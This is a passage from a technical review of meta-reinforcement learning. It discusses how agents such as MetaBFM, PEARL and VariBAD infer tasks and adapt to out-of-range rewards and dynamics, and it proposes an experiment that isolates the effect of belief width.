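For example, suppose the features are the agent's coordinates, and the designer has only rewarded moving east, $z = (1, 0)$, or north, $z = (0, 1)$. On a new task, the agent gets −1 at position $(1, 0)$ and 1 at $(0, 1)$. The best fit is $z = (-1, 1)$, which rewards moving north-west. An ordinary meta-trained agent has never had a reason to go that way, but this one may already have practised with that vector. However, the agent couldn't represent a goal at a particular spot in the middle of a room without richer features, because no weighted sum of the coordinates peaks there.

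GLiBRL also infers the task by regression on learned features, but its policy trains only on the designer's tasks. To handle unknown dynamics, MetaBFM adds a transformer that summarises the history in a vector. The transformer learns by predicting the agent's past actions and a compressed version of the next state.

MetaBFM trains on the designer's rewards too, and the user can choose its mode after training. In reward-following mode it behaves like an ordinary meta-trained agent, in inference mode it acts on the estimated $z$, and in exploration mode it looks for new states.

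Grigsby and colleagues first tested this in a navigation problem with an unknown wind and an unknown goal on a circle. The agent trained with winds from all directions but with no goals in the upper-left quarter. On goals from the other three quarters, reward-following mode nearly matched ordinary meta-reinforcement learning. On goals from the excluded quarter, inference mode did significantly better than the ordinary agent. The reward rises smoothly towards the goal, as in the navigation problem of Xiong and colleagues, so the ordinary agent received evidence of the goal's location but failed to use it.

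Inference mode was slow, however. Performance on the excluded goals kept improving for more than 20 episodes, whereas training trials lasted only three. This improvement is probably the best evidence so far that gathering more data about an out-of-range task helps an agent whose weights stay fixed. But more data both narrows the range of plausible $z$ and moves the estimate towards the right one, and Grigsby and colleagues did not separate these effects. The excluded goals were outside the range of the designer's rewards, but they were less foreign to this agent than to the ordinary one because it had practised with a much wider range of $z$.

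A second experiment combined held-out dynamics with out-of-range rewards. Grigsby and colleagues trained the agent on 10,000 simulated walkers with different bodies, always rewarding it for walking forwards, then tested it on new bodies and new rewards. Reward-following mode did about as well as ordinary meta-reinforcement learning at walking forwards, standing and running. The ordinary agent failed to follow the new rewards for crouching, walking while crouched and walking backwards. Inference mode kept improving long after two episodes, the length of a training trial, but was clearly weaker than reward-following mode at walking forwards.

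On Meta-World's ML45 benchmark, MetaBFM matched ordinary meta-reinforcement learning on the 45 training tasks but failed on the five new kinds of task in both reward-following and inference mode. (GLiBRL's successes on ML45's test tasks were also narrow, mostly locking and unlocking doors.) Grigsby and colleagues then set an easier test, where the robot's gripper had to reach a hidden point that the agent had visited while exploring. Inference mode improved steadily over many episodes, while the other modes' success rates stayed near chance. The method therefore seems able to combine a new reward with movements it has practised, but not to produce new skills.

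One of their preliminary experiments gives a rare measurement of how much an inferred summary of the task helps inside and outside the training range. A simulated humanoid had to copy recorded human movements under varying wind and gravity. The table gives the average error in the humanoid's joint positions.

| Training | Familiar wind and gravity | Out-of-range wind and gravity |
|---|---|---|
| No variation in wind or gravity | 117.2 | 194.7 |
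| Varied wind and gravity | 132.7 | 151.6 |
| Varied, with an inferred summary of the dynamics | 121.5 | 145.9 |

The summary reduced the error by 8 per cent under familiar conditions and by 4 per cent under out-of-range conditions. Varied training had a much larger effect out of range, reducing the error by 22 per cent even for an agent that could not infer the conditions. An agent can therefore gain more from behaviour that works under many conditions than from knowing which condition it is in. The experiment did not measure how certain the summary was.

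### When the agent knows the task

Stoican, Cangelosi and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Exploration in Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Task Reconstruction*, tested an agent that received the true task description. Their method normally trains an exploration policy to collect a small, informative set of data, from which an encoder infers the task. In their published code, this experiment replaces the encoder's output with the true task information and skips training the encoder and exploration policy. The experiment uses a fixed set of tasks from the MEWA benchmark.

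Stoican and colleagues found that adaptation was harder than researchers had assumed, even when the agent had full task information and so no uncertainty about the task. Policies adapted to new tasks successfully when they were trained with a learned "meta-reward", an additional training signal that encourages learning to adapt. This suggests that the policy was the weak part, at least on this benchmark. The result doesn't show how often that is true elsewhere, and an agent that must discover its task for itself could struggle both to identify the task and to adapt to it.

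Lee and Chung give a similar explanation for PEARL's poor results on new running directions and speeds. PEARL had collected two episodes of data by the time it was scored, but its policy had never trained on the latent vectors those data produced. They didn't decode PEARL's belief, so they can't rule out that the vectors themselves were wrong.

How the policy receives information about the task also matters. Most agents feed the state and the belief into the policy side by side, whereas the recurrent hypernetwork of Beck and colleagues uses its memory to generate the policy's weights. This could help if, for example, a cart at position $x$ should move away from the centre in some tasks and towards it in others, so that the right action is $gx$, with $g$ equal to 1 or −1 depending on the task. A single linear layer that receives $g$ and $x$ side by side can only add multiples of them, and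 no such sum equals $gx$ in both kinds of task. A hypernetwork can produce the right action directly by using $g$ as the weight on $x$. An ordinary network with more layers can learn the same rule, but it has to learn the multiplication during training.

Beck and colleagues call hypernetworks crucial to getting the best performance from recurrent agents. Their agent's success against VariBAD suggests that a better policy architecture can help as much as a better-defined belief. But the comparison doesn't completely isolate the policy's effect, because reward trains the memory and the hypernetwork together, so changing the policy can also change the memory. The test tasks also came from the training distribution, so the result doesn't extend to out-of-range tasks.

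### Changing only the width

Researchers could change a belief's width by varying the amount of data, the weight on the KL penalty, the temperature or the noise in the latent variable. None of the experiments above did this while holding everything else fixed, and no other published study appears to have done it on unseen tasks. The claim that a more concentrated belief causes better performance on unseen tasks has therefore not been tested directly.

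| Study | Test tasks | Main difference between the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Chung | Out-of-range goals, directions and speeds | Training on imaginary tasks |
| Xiong and colleagues | Out-of-range goals, speeds and robots | Fixed weights or continued training |
| Bhatia and colleagues | Familiar kinds of task with changed frequencies, and modified grids | Value estimates as extra inputs |
| Grigsby and colleagues | Out-of-range rewards, some with held-out dynamics | Practice without rewards, and regression on the new ones |
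| Stoican and colleagues | New tasks with the task information supplied | An additional training reward |
| Beck and colleagues | Tasks from the training distribution | How the memory controls the policy |

The closest experiments removed the KL term. When Zintgraf and colleagues did this in VariBAD, the latent variance fell close to zero and returns dropped slightly. When Kuo and colleagues did it in their predictive agent, its beliefs matched the exact ones less closely in most problems. Both groups trained a new encoder without the term, which could change the belief's centre as well as its width. Both also made the comparison on the kinds of task the agents had trained on. De Vries and colleagues likewise used familiar kinds of task when they reported overconfidence in recurrent memories.

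*Entropy Regularized Task Representation Learning for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is only an apparent exception. It reports better returns than earlier methods on MuJoCo tasks both inside and outside the training distribution, but its method is designed to remove information about the data-collecting policy from the task representation. Such information misleads the agent in the corridor example, which infers the task from the direction of travel. Removing a false clue can make a belief wider or narrower, and either way it also changes which task the belief favours.

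A direct test is hard to design. A new policy trained on the latent means and rescaled variances of a trained VariBAD model could learn to undo the rescaling, since multiplying all the variances by the same factor loses no information. Any difference in performance would then come from how easy the inputs were to learn from. Rescaling the variances without retraining the policy avoids this problem, but it gives the policy combinations of means and variances that it did not see in training, which alone could harm its performance.

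An agent that acts on samples from its belief, as PEARL does, offers a cleaner test. Its policy does not take the variance as input, so the variance affects behaviour only through the samples. Researchers could freeze the whole agent and rescale only the variances at test time, on training tasks, held-out tasks and out-of-range tasks. Because smaller variances would also reduce exploration, they would need to rescale only in the last episode, after the agent had collected the same data at every setting. They would also need to measure how far each mean was from the right latent vector. If reducing the variance raised returns when the mean was close to that vector and lowered them when it was far away, the benefit of a concentrated belief would depend on accurate inference. If returns on new tasks stayed low at every variance, even when the agent was given a vector known to represent the right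 task, the policy would be the more likely cause.
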